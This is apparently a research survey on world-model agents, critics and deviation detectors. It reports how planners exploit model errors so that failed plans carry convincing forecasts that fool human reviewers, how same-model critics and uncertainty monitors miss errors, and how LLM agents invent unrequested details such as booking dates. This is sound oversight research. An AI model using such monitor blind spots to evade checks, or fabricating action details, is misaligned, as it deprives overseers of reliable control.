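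The test runs used random actions, which a trained agent rarely takes, so the researchers repeated the test on runs from each agent's own controller. Consistency was equal or lower in every case but one. They also tested a large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks and found no correlation between reward and consistency across those tasks (−0.11). On most tasks with a simulated walker, the model earned close to the maximum reward with a consistency near zero, even though it received exact states.

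A low score doesn't identify the faulty module either. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner a perfect simulator as its world model and added noise to perception, consistency collapsed while the reward could stay high. The 35 cm gap in the warehouse also didn't show which module was at fault. A planner that observes again after every action can also tolerate errors in the later steps of its forecasts.

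### Planning with the world model alone

If an agent does well despite poor forecasts, some other part must be making up for them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this by removing the other parts of TD-MPC2. The complete agent plans only three steps ahead. Its policy suggests some of the actions, a reward predictor scores each step, and a value critic estimates what will follow. These three parts are called heads because they all read from the same latent state. The researchers removed them, froze the perception module and the world model, and built a planner that used nothing else from the agent:

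1. The perception module encodes the current observation.
2. The planner proposes 300 sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the latent states that each would produce.
3. A probe $g$ translates each predicted latent state into physical quantities, such as the angle of the pole.
4. The planner scores each sequence by its distance from a goal state $s^*$, such as an upright pole, added up over the $H$ predicted steps:

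$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{d} w_d \left( g(\hat z_{t+h})_d - s^*_d \right)^2.$$

5. The planner generates new sequences similar to the best 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds.
6. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

(Reacher needed a smaller search.) The value critic had also allowed the agent to plan over a short horizon. A pole often has to swing the wrong way before it can swing up, and a three-step forecast won't show why that helps. Without the critic, even the versions with accurate forecasts did about as well as random actions on the two swing-up tasks when they planned ten steps ahead or fewer. The researchers therefore tried horizons of up to 75 steps, and at the longer ones the rewards were roughly:

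| Task | World model trained on exact states | World model trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 900 | 550 |
| CartPole | 900 | 400 |
| Reacher | 950 | 950 |

The world model alone matched the complete agent when given exact states, but with images it fell far short on Pendulum and CartPole, where consistency was close to zero. Reacher was an exception because consistency remained higher and the arm can reach its target by looking one step ahead. This suggests that the heads had been doing work that the design assigns to the world model. Some of the drop may come from the probe, which was trained on real latent states and may be less accurate on predicted ones. But the same kind of probe worked well with the exact-state versions, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

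A critic can store a lot of information about how the world works. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* describes P-learning, a method that searches for the world model most consistent with an agent's Q-values. The paper applies it to a Reacher agent that had learned only four goals, all about position. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model did nearly as well as possible on goals about speed. A critic trained on a single goal may contain less information. For example, in a maze where a square's value depends only on its distance from the exit, two squares at the same distance can't be told apart by their Q-values. The TD-MPC2 agents in the head-removal test each had one task, so it's unclear how much of a world model their critics contained.

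The forecasts could mislead someone inspecting the image-trained CartPole agent. A decoded forecast might show the pole falling while the agent keeps it up, because the action came mostly from the policy and the critic. The engineer could inspect the world model and still not know what the agent's choice was based on.

### Whether the model predicts the effect of an action

Latent rollout consistency evaluates the whole latent vector, including parts that may not matter. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) instead tests whether the model predicts how actions change quantities that matter to the task, such as running speed.

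The simpler of the two tests measures operator error. A probe reads the task quantities from a predicted latent state, and Vakalis compares them with their real values after the same actions. Across five released sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, a simulated runner, agents with larger operator errors tended to earn less reward (rank correlation −0.90). Their reward-prediction error stayed small and varied little, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had the worst operator error and performed very poorly when it planned, but its reward predictions were among the best, so anyone monitoring only those would have missed the problem.

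The sample is very small, with only five models, and they share a training recipe. If operator error and reward were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would still occur about 4% of the time. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the lack of a correlation across 30 tasks, because that comparison looked at one model on many tasks, some much easier than others to solve with poor forecasts. Vakalis compared several models on the same task and counted only quantities relevant to it.

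#### Three gates

Operator error can be high because the latent state lacks the information or because the world model changes it wrongly. Vakalis separates these causes with a second test that has three gates. In the warehouse they would work like this:

1. **Capture:** the probe has to read the box's position from a real observation before the push.
2. **Resolvable real effect:** the robot makes several different pushes from the same starting point, and the probe has to pick up the differences between their real results.
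3. **Propagation:** the world model predicts the results of the same pushes, and the same probe reads the predictions.

If either of the first two gates fails, Vakalis draws no conclusion from the third, because the probe could have caused a bad result. If both pass, Vakalis compares the predicted effects with a forecast that the action changes nothing, and with what the probe reads from the real result.

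On Cheetah, the quantity was the speed of the runner's torso five steps later. Vakalis also tested Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge. PreJEPA is a set of five predictors that share one frozen image encoder. The table gives $R^2$ at each gate:

| Model and task | Capture | Real effect | Predicted effect | Runs clearly worse than predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
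| LeWorldModel, Cheetah | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 of 3 |

LeWorldModel's latent state contained the runner's speed, but the model predicted poorly how actions would change that speed. Its $R^2$ was between −6.33 and −3.36, which means its squared errors were roughly four to seven times as large as those from predicting no effect. The probe could only just detect the real effects on Cheetah, so some of the error may come from how the probe decoded the predictions.

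In these failed predictions, the overall predicted change in the latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, but the part that encoded the runner's speed was wrong in direction and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A deviation detector that measures the overall distance between latent states might therefore fail to flag the error.

No PreJEPA run showed the severe pattern. Those models made a milder error, shrinking the predicted effects almost to zero, but in all five runs the predictions were still clearly worse than what the probe read from the real results. On Finger Spin, three LeWorldModel runs differed only in their random training seed, yet one showed the severe pattern and two did not. An inspector who has tested one trained model therefore can't assume that another trained the same way will behave the same.

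LeWorldModel's failure on Cheetah is surprising because its operator error on the simpler Cheetah test was less than half that of TD-MPC2. Vakalis says that the two tests measure different properties. A plausible explanation is that much of what happens next doesn't depend on the action. If a conveyor belt moves a box 100 cm and the robot's push adds 5 cm, a forecast of 95 cm is only 10 cm off, but it gets the direction of the push's effect wrong. A planner needs an accurate prediction of that effect to choose between pushes.

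The audit is also difficult to carry out. Of the 32 systems Vakalis considered, only the five PreJEPA runs met all the original criteria. In another audit of three TD-MPC2 runs, every test ended at one of the first two gates, so the audit gave no verdict on the predictions. Results can also depend on which of the model's values are probed. In DreamerV3, the probe found the task quantities in the values that define a probability distribution over latent states, but not in a state sampled from that distribution. DreamerV3 uses sampled states when it predicts future states.

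#### When copies of a model disagree

Some deviation detectors respond to the world model's uncertainty, which engineers often estimate by training several versions of the model and measuring how much their forecasts disagree. Vakalis tested whether the PreJEPA models disagreed most where their errors were largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions like those of a trained agent, but 0.027, or almost none, for random actions. Such a detector could therefore work well during a robot's normal routine but fail when the robot does something new.

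An obvious fix is to add a second signal that measures how far the situation is from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking of errors for PreJEPA. When Vakalis applied the same formula unchanged to other models, the ranking got slightly worse. The correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.417 to 0.388 for LeWorldModel. Disagreement alone was the safer choice for a model on which nobody had tested the correction.

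*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling pattern in Dreamer-type models. When a forecast begins in an unfamiliar state, it can drift towards latent states that were common in training. The versions of the model agree about those states, so disagreement falls even as the forecast gets further from reality. In the warehouse, a forecast about an oddly shaped box might turn into a forecast about an ordinary one after a few steps, and the uncertainty would disappear. A comparison model that predicted physical measurements became unstable in unfamiliar states, and its disagreement stayed high. Berger and colleagues identified the drift by looking at plots of the forecasts, so they present it as an observation and not a definitive finding.

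### Training a more faithful model

Accurate dynamics may depend largely on training. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) makes two main changes to LeWorldModel's approach. Its world model predicts how fast the latent state is changing, whereas LeWorldModel predicts the next latent state directly. Training also compares predictions with reality over 10 to 40 steps instead of one, which penalizes errors that build up gradually. In tests on CartPole, extending the training horizon from one step to 20 raised consistency one second ahead from 0% to 86% or more.

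The resulting agent has no reward predictor, value critic or policy. Like LeWorldModel, it searches for actions that lead towards a goal given as an image. The table compares agents that work from images. SIGReg, LeWorldModel's safeguard, keeps the latent vectors spread out. Contrastive training also spreads them out, by pushing apart the vectors of different observations.

| Agent | Consistency 1 second ahead | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
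|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| One-step baseline with SIGReg | 37% | 12 | 87 | 201 |
| world2vec with SIGReg | 96% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec with contrastive training | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The world2vec models have about 300,000 parameters, compared with 5 million for TD-MPC2 and 17 million for DreamerV3. They trained for each task on 200,000 images of random actions, without rewards, whereas the two larger models trained by attempting the tasks and learning from rewards. The contrastive version of world2vec, using only its forecasts, did about as well as the larger models on Pendulum and Reacher.

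It failed on CartPole, despite a consistency of 98% on that task. Schmidt and colleagues ran a stricter test, which checked whether the predicted latent state was closer to the true future observation than to any of 512 others. This was true only 39% of the time on CartPole. They also trained LeWorldModel on their own Reacher data. It reached a consistency of 95% and did well on the stricter test too, but earned only 21 points. The researchers suggest that it predicts the effects of random actions well but fails on the unusual action sequences that a planner considers. MuZero's model had the same weakness, which a test on recorded runs can easily miss.

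These experiments bear most directly on two premises of the argument for factored agents, namely that each module computes what it is labeled as computing and that the agent's readable states produce its actions. The image-trained TD-MPC2 agents are counterexamples to both on Pendulum and CartPole. In world2vec, the planner can use only the forecasts to choose actions, and on two tasks those forecasts were good enough. That is a reason to prefer designs in which a poor world model makes the agent visibly fail, even if those designs score lower for now.

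The premise that people can read the states has weaker support. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the neural network that predicts changes with short polynomial equations, which a person could in principle read. The equations predicted about as well as a neural network on 71 chaotic systems, none of which involved choosing actions or processing camera images. For one system, chosen from the ten with the best forecasts, they wrote out the recovered equations next to the true ones. They first had to use the system's true states to translate the learned coordinates into the real ones. An engineer with a warehouse robot would have the equations but not the true states needed to translate them.

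## Tests of critics and of planning against a learned model

A world model that is accurate on recorded actions can still mislead a planner, because a planner that picks actions with low predicted cost tends to pick those whose cost the model underestimates. Byrnes argued that a planner would end up searching for its critic's mistakes, and researchers have now measured this model exploitation in several planners. Others have tested critics that review the actions of language-model agents. Those critics often fail for a different reason: they have no information the agent lacks.

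### How a search exploits the model

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split the predicted cost of an action $a$ into its true cost and an error term:

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a).$$

The term $\epsilon$ is the model's optimism, the amount by which it underestimates the cost. A gradient-based planner changes the action in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest:

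$$-\frac{\partial C_{\text{pred}}}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial C_{\text{true}}}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial \epsilon}{\partial a}.$$

The first term on the right lowers the true cost, and the second raises the optimism. The planner can calculate only their sum, so it can't follow either term alone.

Suppose the warehouse robot can vary how hard and how high up it pushes the box. Its planner starts with a gentle push that would leave the box 25 cm short of the mark. Pushing harder moves the box closer. Pushing higher makes no difference, but the world model wrongly predicts that it helps, so the planner increases both force and height. At the arm's maximum force, the box would still stop 10 cm short. After that, the planner can lower the predicted cost only by raising the arm, and it does so until the predicted cost is 0, while the true cost stays at 10.

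Many planners, including the one that used only TD-MPC2's world model, sample action sequences instead of following a gradient. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that any search method can exploit a model's errors, because a search for low predicted cost will also favour errors that lower it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares both approaches in simulation. At the shortest planning horizon, every planner overestimated its future reward by 2.05 to 2.19, whether or not it used gradients.

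### The same critic with different plans

Liu and colleagues measured exploitation in H-JEPA, a three-level planner co-developed by LeCun and named after his layered world model. It steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze using overhead images. The upper levels choose subgoals, and the bottom level chooses movements by starting with random actions and improving them over up to 90 gradient steps. At 720 points in the maze runs, the researchers took plans from different stages of the search, executed each from the same simulator state, and measured how far from its subgoal the robot ended up in latent space.

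The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose slightly to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, by 10.0 in total, so optimism (the true error minus the predicted error) rose from 8.6 to 16.7. This increase accounted for about 80% of the apparent improvement.

As in LeWorldModel, the critic is a fixed distance formula, so any error in the forecast becomes an error in the score. To find out whether the scores were still useful for comparing plans, Liu and colleagues gave the frozen model eight plans at a time from three sources. Some were recorded actions from similar situations, some came from a network trained to propose actions that lead to the goal, and some were the results of H-JEPA's own gradient search. The researchers then executed all of them at 300 saved states:

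| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and true error | Model picked the best of eight | True error of the plan it picked | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

A random choice would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model was useless for ranking plans from a search that had used its own predictions. It could still rank the other plans because comparing them cancels any error they share. If the model scores all eight plans 5 too low, their order doesn't change. Gradient search moves each plan towards nearby errors, which differ from plan to plan and so don't cancel. The drop may also be partly because eight winners of the same kind of search are probably more alike than eight recorded actions, and similar plans are harder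 to rank.

Either way, an engineer who tested this critic on recorded actions would conclude that it works, and might then use it in a planner whose plans it can't tell apart. Testing the critic alone can mislead because its reliability depends on what proposes the plans. Language models that check answers have a similar problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that the same checker catches fewer wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them, partly because weaker models make obvious mistakes such as contradicting themselves.

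The table also shows that ranking actions well isn't enough to get good results. The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but the ones it picked had the worst results because nobody had chosen the recorded actions with the current goal in mind.

Liu and colleagues used these findings to build a planner, CriticJEPA, in which the trained network proposes plans and the frozen world model selects among them. A variant first improves each proposal with five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original. H-JEPA reached the goal in 67.6% of maze runs. Following a single proposal without selection succeeded in 44.7% of runs, and selecting among many succeeded in 78.7%. Adding the five gradient steps raised this to 89.1% with a twenty-sixth of H-JEPA's computation. The same world model was therefore much more useful for judging sensible proposals than for guiding a long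 search. But on a task with a robot arm and a cube, a single proposal already succeeded every time, so selection could not improve the success rate.

In the same study, a probe translated H-JEPA's top-level subgoals into maze coordinates. On tasks that H-JEPA solved only sometimes, 2.34% of the subgoals in failed runs lay inside a wall, compared with 0.89% in successful runs. A person inspecting the subgoals could reject the ones inside walls at a glance, but nearly all the subgoals in failed runs would pass that check.

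### Failed plans with convincing forecasts

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found similar problems in planners that search by sampling. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner refined its plan over 30 rounds, and the researchers executed the plan after each one. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39%, although the predicted cost kept falling. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

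The model's own predictions were almost no help in identifying failed plans. On the wall task, Tian and colleagues found that the predicted cost identified them with an AUROC of only 0.51. AUROC is the probability that a score rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted final state didn't look strange either, because it was almost always as close to the training data as a real image. An engineer reviewing such a plan would see the agent arrive at its goal. This seriously weakens the argument that people can read a plan and veto it, because the search favours plans whose forecasts are wrong but convincing.

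In the wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the positions and retraining raised the success rate of the final plan from 39% to 82%.

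They also developed a repair that doesn't require anyone to find the fault. A small network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match that estimate. This round-trip check raised success on the wall task to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the two cases they timed. It did not significantly help planners that rarely lost solved problems, and one of those succeeded 52% of the time with the check and 67% without it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes the more direct remedy of executing the plans that the search produces and retraining the world model on the results.

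A more accurate model reduces exploitation but doesn't rule it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order, so that the one it prefers is worse in reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists for any imperfect model once the set of policies is large enough, apart from a few degenerate cases. Many of these reversals will be too small to matter. The paper therefore also derives how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal larger than some tolerance $\tau$ becomes possible:

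$$H = \frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. If $\tau = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps, about ten times as far, requires $\delta = 0.0001$, which means a model a hundred times as accurate. Nobody can measure $\delta$ for a robot with a camera, because it is the worst error over every possible state and action, but the formula helps explain why short plans are safer.

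### A critic that reads the same history

Language-model agents often include a critic that is just a second call to the same model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tests whether this helps. Its 50 tasks include stacking blocks and assigning hospital patients to beds, and ten of them have no solution. The agent receives each task in plain English. A hidden description in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, determines whether each action is allowed and whether the goal has been reached, so the results don't depend on another language model's judgment.

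The researchers ran 1,800 attempts with four models. In the offline tests, a model had to write a complete plan. In the online tests, an agent acted one step at a time and could look up the current state at any point, but a single disallowed action ended the attempt. The best offline setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best online setup solved only 40%. Acting online should be no harder, since an agent can write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The online agents looked up the state before only 7% of their actions.

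Adding a critic to review every proposed action didn't help. The baseline in this table is ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning and then makes one tool call:

| Averaged or totalled over four models | ReAct | ReAct with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks solved | 23% | 19% |
| Solvable tasks ended by a disallowed action | 67% | 66% |
| Solvable tasks that ran out of steps | 0.6% | 15% |
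| Unsolvable tasks recognised, out of 40 attempts | 5 | 0 |

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues attribute the agents' failures to overconfidence, with agents acting on assumptions about the state that they rarely check. The critic used the same model as the agent, read the same history, and couldn't look up the state either. In the hospital tasks, discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty, but the tool confirms only the discharge. If the agent doesn't account for this and gives the bed to someone else, the critic has to detect the mistake from the same text. Each rejection also used up one of the agent's limited steps, which explains the extra timeouts.

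The experiment deliberately used older models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, and ran each setup once per task. With 40 solvable tasks, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more, so the critic may have helped or hurt by less than that.

A critic without new information can still be useful if it has a better procedure. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the requirements of each action in its own plan, one at a time, and write down the resulting state. Over repeated revisions, this raised its accuracy on a set of block-stacking problems from 49.8% to 89.3%. The critic in the formal tests had a looser instruction to judge whether a move was safe and valid. It also had to be right at every step, whereas Gemini could revise its whole plan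 before it was scored. The Monitor in MAP, another critic made from the same model as its actor, also worked well when it had explicit rules to check.

However, a critic tends to miss more errors when it is the same model as the solver. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds the same bias within families of related models, with checkers accepting more wrong answers the more similar they are to the solver.

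### A critic inside the actor

In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a critic that uses the agent's internal state to look for cases where the agent fills in details the user never gave. For example, a user might ask for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, and the agent might book one on a date it made up. The text of the booking is little help in detecting this, since an invented date looks like any other.

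Their Latent Critic is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen language model. It processes the tool call as the model writes it and then outputs a verdict such as "ungrounded: date" before the call runs. The researchers compared it with an external judge, a separate model trained on the same examples that reads only the text, and with a linear probe on the unmodified internal state. These are their AUROC scores for two agents, on tasks similar to the training data and on tasks from a different source:

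| | Qwen3-4B, similar tasks | Qwen3-4B, different tasks | xLAM-2-8B, similar tasks | xLAM-2-8B, different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |
| External judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |

The Latent Critic clearly outperformed the judge on Qwen. On xLAM its lead was within the margin of error, and on unfamiliar tasks both were only somewhat better than guessing. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh explain that the critic is reliable only if the underlying model detects that a detail is missing. For example, when a user gives a time but no date, the model may treat the whole entry as known, and the critic can miss the invented date.

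It's less clear how much of the critic's performance comes from the agent's internal state. A linear probe scored 0.782 on that state, but 0.944 on the version altered by the adapter. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh conclude that the adapter amplifies a signal the model already had. But the adapter also reads the whole conversation and was trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it may have learned some of the distinction itself, which would make the critic partly a second judge that shares most of the agent's weights.

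On tasks similar to the training data, the share of executed details that were correct rose from 49.7% to 69.8% when the system blocked bad calls and told the agent which detail it had made up. The agent recovered from 37% of the blocks, compared with 24% when it was told only that it had hallucinated. On the unfamiliar tasks, it completed only about 2% with or without the critic, mostly because of other mistakes.

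### What each critic adds

These results make more sense if one asks what information each critic has that the actor doesn't:

| Critic | What it has that the actor lacks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| World model in CriticJEPA | A forecast of where each proposed plan leads | On plans that a search has already optimised against its forecasts |
| Critic in the formal tests | Nothing beyond a second look at the same text | On mistakes that the same model tends to miss twice |
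| Latent Critic | Signals from the actor's processing that its text doesn't show | On gaps that the actor's processing doesn't register |

The forecasts in CriticJEPA add new information only if the proposals were generated without them. If the actor searches against the same forecasts, it has already used all the information the critic could provide, so the critic is in much the same position as the one in the formal tests. The Latent Critic has an advantage over a reader of the text, but it can't correct an error that is present throughout the model. None of these critics observes the world independently, so an error in the actor's observations could mislead both actor and critic, which is a form of common-mode failure.

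Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested a critic that can inspect a coding agent's work directly. After the agent finishes, a separate model with a fresh context runs its own checks in the agent's live workspace and sends back its findings. Averaged over seven coding models, this raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on which of four versions of the critic they used. Telling the agents at the start to check their own work added 1.2 to 3.3 points. The two versions that also read the agent's history raised accuracy more on this benchmark than the two that didn't, but a second benchmark showed no consistent difference. Sharing the history therefore doesn't seem to do harm if the critic can also run tests. The critic was a different model from all seven agents, which may also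 have helped. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent for business tasks, and identifies reading the results back through separate code as the most important part of the agent's checking loop.

A critic that uses tools depends on what they return. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made tools return faulty results. Agents flagged the problem in 91% of trials when the tool gave an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible but wrong value.

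## Trials of deviation detectors

A critic judges an action before the agent takes it, but a deviation detector can also use evidence of what happens afterwards. In trials on robot arms, the best detectors caught more than 90% of failures. Their practical value also depends on how often they raise false alarms and whether an engineer can work out what caused an alarm.

### Four signals from a world model

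Wan and colleagues list four scores that a monitor can compute from a world model: trajectory likelihood, latent discrepancy, model uncertainty and reachability value.

Trajectory likelihood compares a run with the recordings that a video model learned from. The model assigns each new image a probability given the earlier ones, and the score adds up the logarithms:

$$\sum_t \log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t).$$

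A low total means the run looks unusual, but a run can look ordinary and still be wrong, as when the warehouse robot smoothly pushes a box to the wrong mark.

Latent discrepancy is the deviation $d_{t+1}$ between the predicted and observed latent states. Wan and colleagues cite work by Garrido and others that used it to recognise physically implausible events in video without training a separate detector. This worked much better than predicting pixels or asking a multimodal language model.

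Model uncertainty can be measured by comparing a model's forecasts with one another. AHEAD, for example, samples five possible futures and stops looking ahead once they differ too much. The comparison can be made before an action's result is known, so it can give an earlier warning. However, agreement between forecasts can be misleading in situations unlike the training data.

Reachability value compares the futures still open to the agent with a set of failures. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the usual components: an encoder, a latent world model and a classifier $\ell(z)$ that recognises failure. If $\ell$ is negative for failures and positive otherwise, the value in its simplest form is

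$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\}.$$

Suppose a box is sliding towards the edge of a loading dock. At 50 cm from the edge the robot can still block it, so $V$ is positive. At 5 cm the box hasn't fallen, so $\ell$ is still positive, but no action can save it, so $V$ is negative. The calculation relies entirely on the world model's forecasts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that these values can be too optimistic in unfamiliar situations, so a safety filter built on them may miss even known kinds of failure.

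### Setting the threshold

Any of these scores needs a threshold. Many recent detectors set it by conformal calibration, which uses only normal runs. An engineer records $n$ of them, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these maxima from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the maximum at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 normal runs and a 5% target, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. If the next normal run comes from the same source as the other 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which happens 5% of the time. The 5% rate holds for any score, however badly the world model predicts, but it does not measure how many failures the detector will catch.

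Using each run's maximum matters because the detector has many chances to raise a false alarm during a run. If an engineer instead allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps were independent, about 99% of normal 100-step runs would have at least one false alarm.

A 5% target needs at least 19 normal runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score among them. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of runs an engineer might have recorded, so a particular set can produce a false-alarm rate above the target. With 19 runs, the true rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 fall in the lowest-scoring 90% of normal runs. The chance of that is $0.9^{19}$, or about one in seven. Some detectors leave out the $+1$ in the formula. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this and therefore treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

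### A robot that plugs in cables

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested a detector on a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered the robot, so there was no autonomous policy to monitor. The detector's world model predicts in the latent space of an NVIDIA video encoder and has about 570,000 trainable parameters. The team developed it on 83 normal runs and no failures.

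They held out another 14 normal runs and nine failures, most of which were dropped cables. In each of 32 random splits, they used seven of the normal runs to set the threshold, with a false-alarm target of 15%, and the other seven for testing.

| Score | Failures caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| World model's prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
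| Likelihood of the latent state (logpZO) | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| Error in rebuilding the current state | 45.8% | 19.4% |
| Smoothness of the movement | 25.3% | 35.3% |
| Random numbers | 25.7% | 44.7% |

The uncertainty score beat logpZO, the best score without a world model, by 3.8 percentage points. There were only nine failures, so this gap equals about a third of one failed run. In one example, uncertainty rose sharply while the grippers still held a cable that later fell, so the score may give some advance warning. It also rose during aborted attempts to grab a cable, which weren't failures but were rare in the training data.

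Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty works better than prediction error because a forecast can turn out right by luck in an unfamiliar situation. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, found both scores far less useful. They tested the scores on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of a surgical robot on four tasks, two of them simulated. With images from the robot's wrist camera, prediction error caught 19.7% of the failures and uncertainty caught 4.1%. They had to adapt the uncertainty score to their own kind of world model, so this isn't an exact repeat of the earlier test.

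A third score from the same world model caught 95.6% of failures and flagged 2.5% of the successful runs. The model learns to turn random noise into the latent state expected four steps later, given recent images and the robot's commands. The detector runs this process backwards from the state that actually followed, which gives typical noise if the result was normal and values far outside the usual range if it was not. In the warehouse, a firm push might normally move a box 35 to 45 cm. If the model forecasts 40 cm and the box stops at 44, the prediction error increases because of the 4 cm difference, whereas this score increases only if 44 is unusual.

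Giving the detector the arm's commands also helped. Without them, it caught 83.4% of failures. When the arm didn't move as commanded in one task, it caught 11 of 20 cases without the commands and all 20 with them. When the camera froze, it caught two of ten cases without the commands and nine with them, because a frozen image looks normal unless the detector can compare it with a command to move. Camera position made a bigger difference. The same method caught only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace.

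### Longer tasks and other policies

In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with several stages, such as taking hot dogs out of a refrigerator and cooking them in a microwave. Their detector uses V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of Meta's video model that takes a robot's actions into account. They kept its image encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on robot runs. A second network, trained on runs labelled as successes or failures, takes the sequence of predicted latent states and outputs a failure score, so *Foresight* doesn't directly measure the gap between a prediction and what actually happens.

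The table gives AUROC scores, where random guessing would score 0.5. Successful runs averaged about 250 steps on LIBERO-Long, 1,500 on ManiSkill-Long and 8,600 on BEHAVIOR-1K. LSTMs and transformers are two kinds of neural network that process sequences.

| Detector | What it reads | Trained on failures | LIBERO-Long | ManiSkill-Long | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Policy's internal state | No | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
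| RND | Policy's internal state and actions | No | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gauge | World model | No | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| SAFE, LSTM | Policy's internal state | Yes | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Foresight, LSTM | World model | Yes | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Foresight, transformer | World model | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Foresight did best on the two longer benchmarks, but that result is hard to attribute to the world model alone. Of the two LSTM detectors, the one that reads the policy's internal state did better on two of the three benchmarks. Among the detectors trained without failures, the one with a world model never ranked first. On the longest tasks, training on failures seems to matter at least as much as having a world model.

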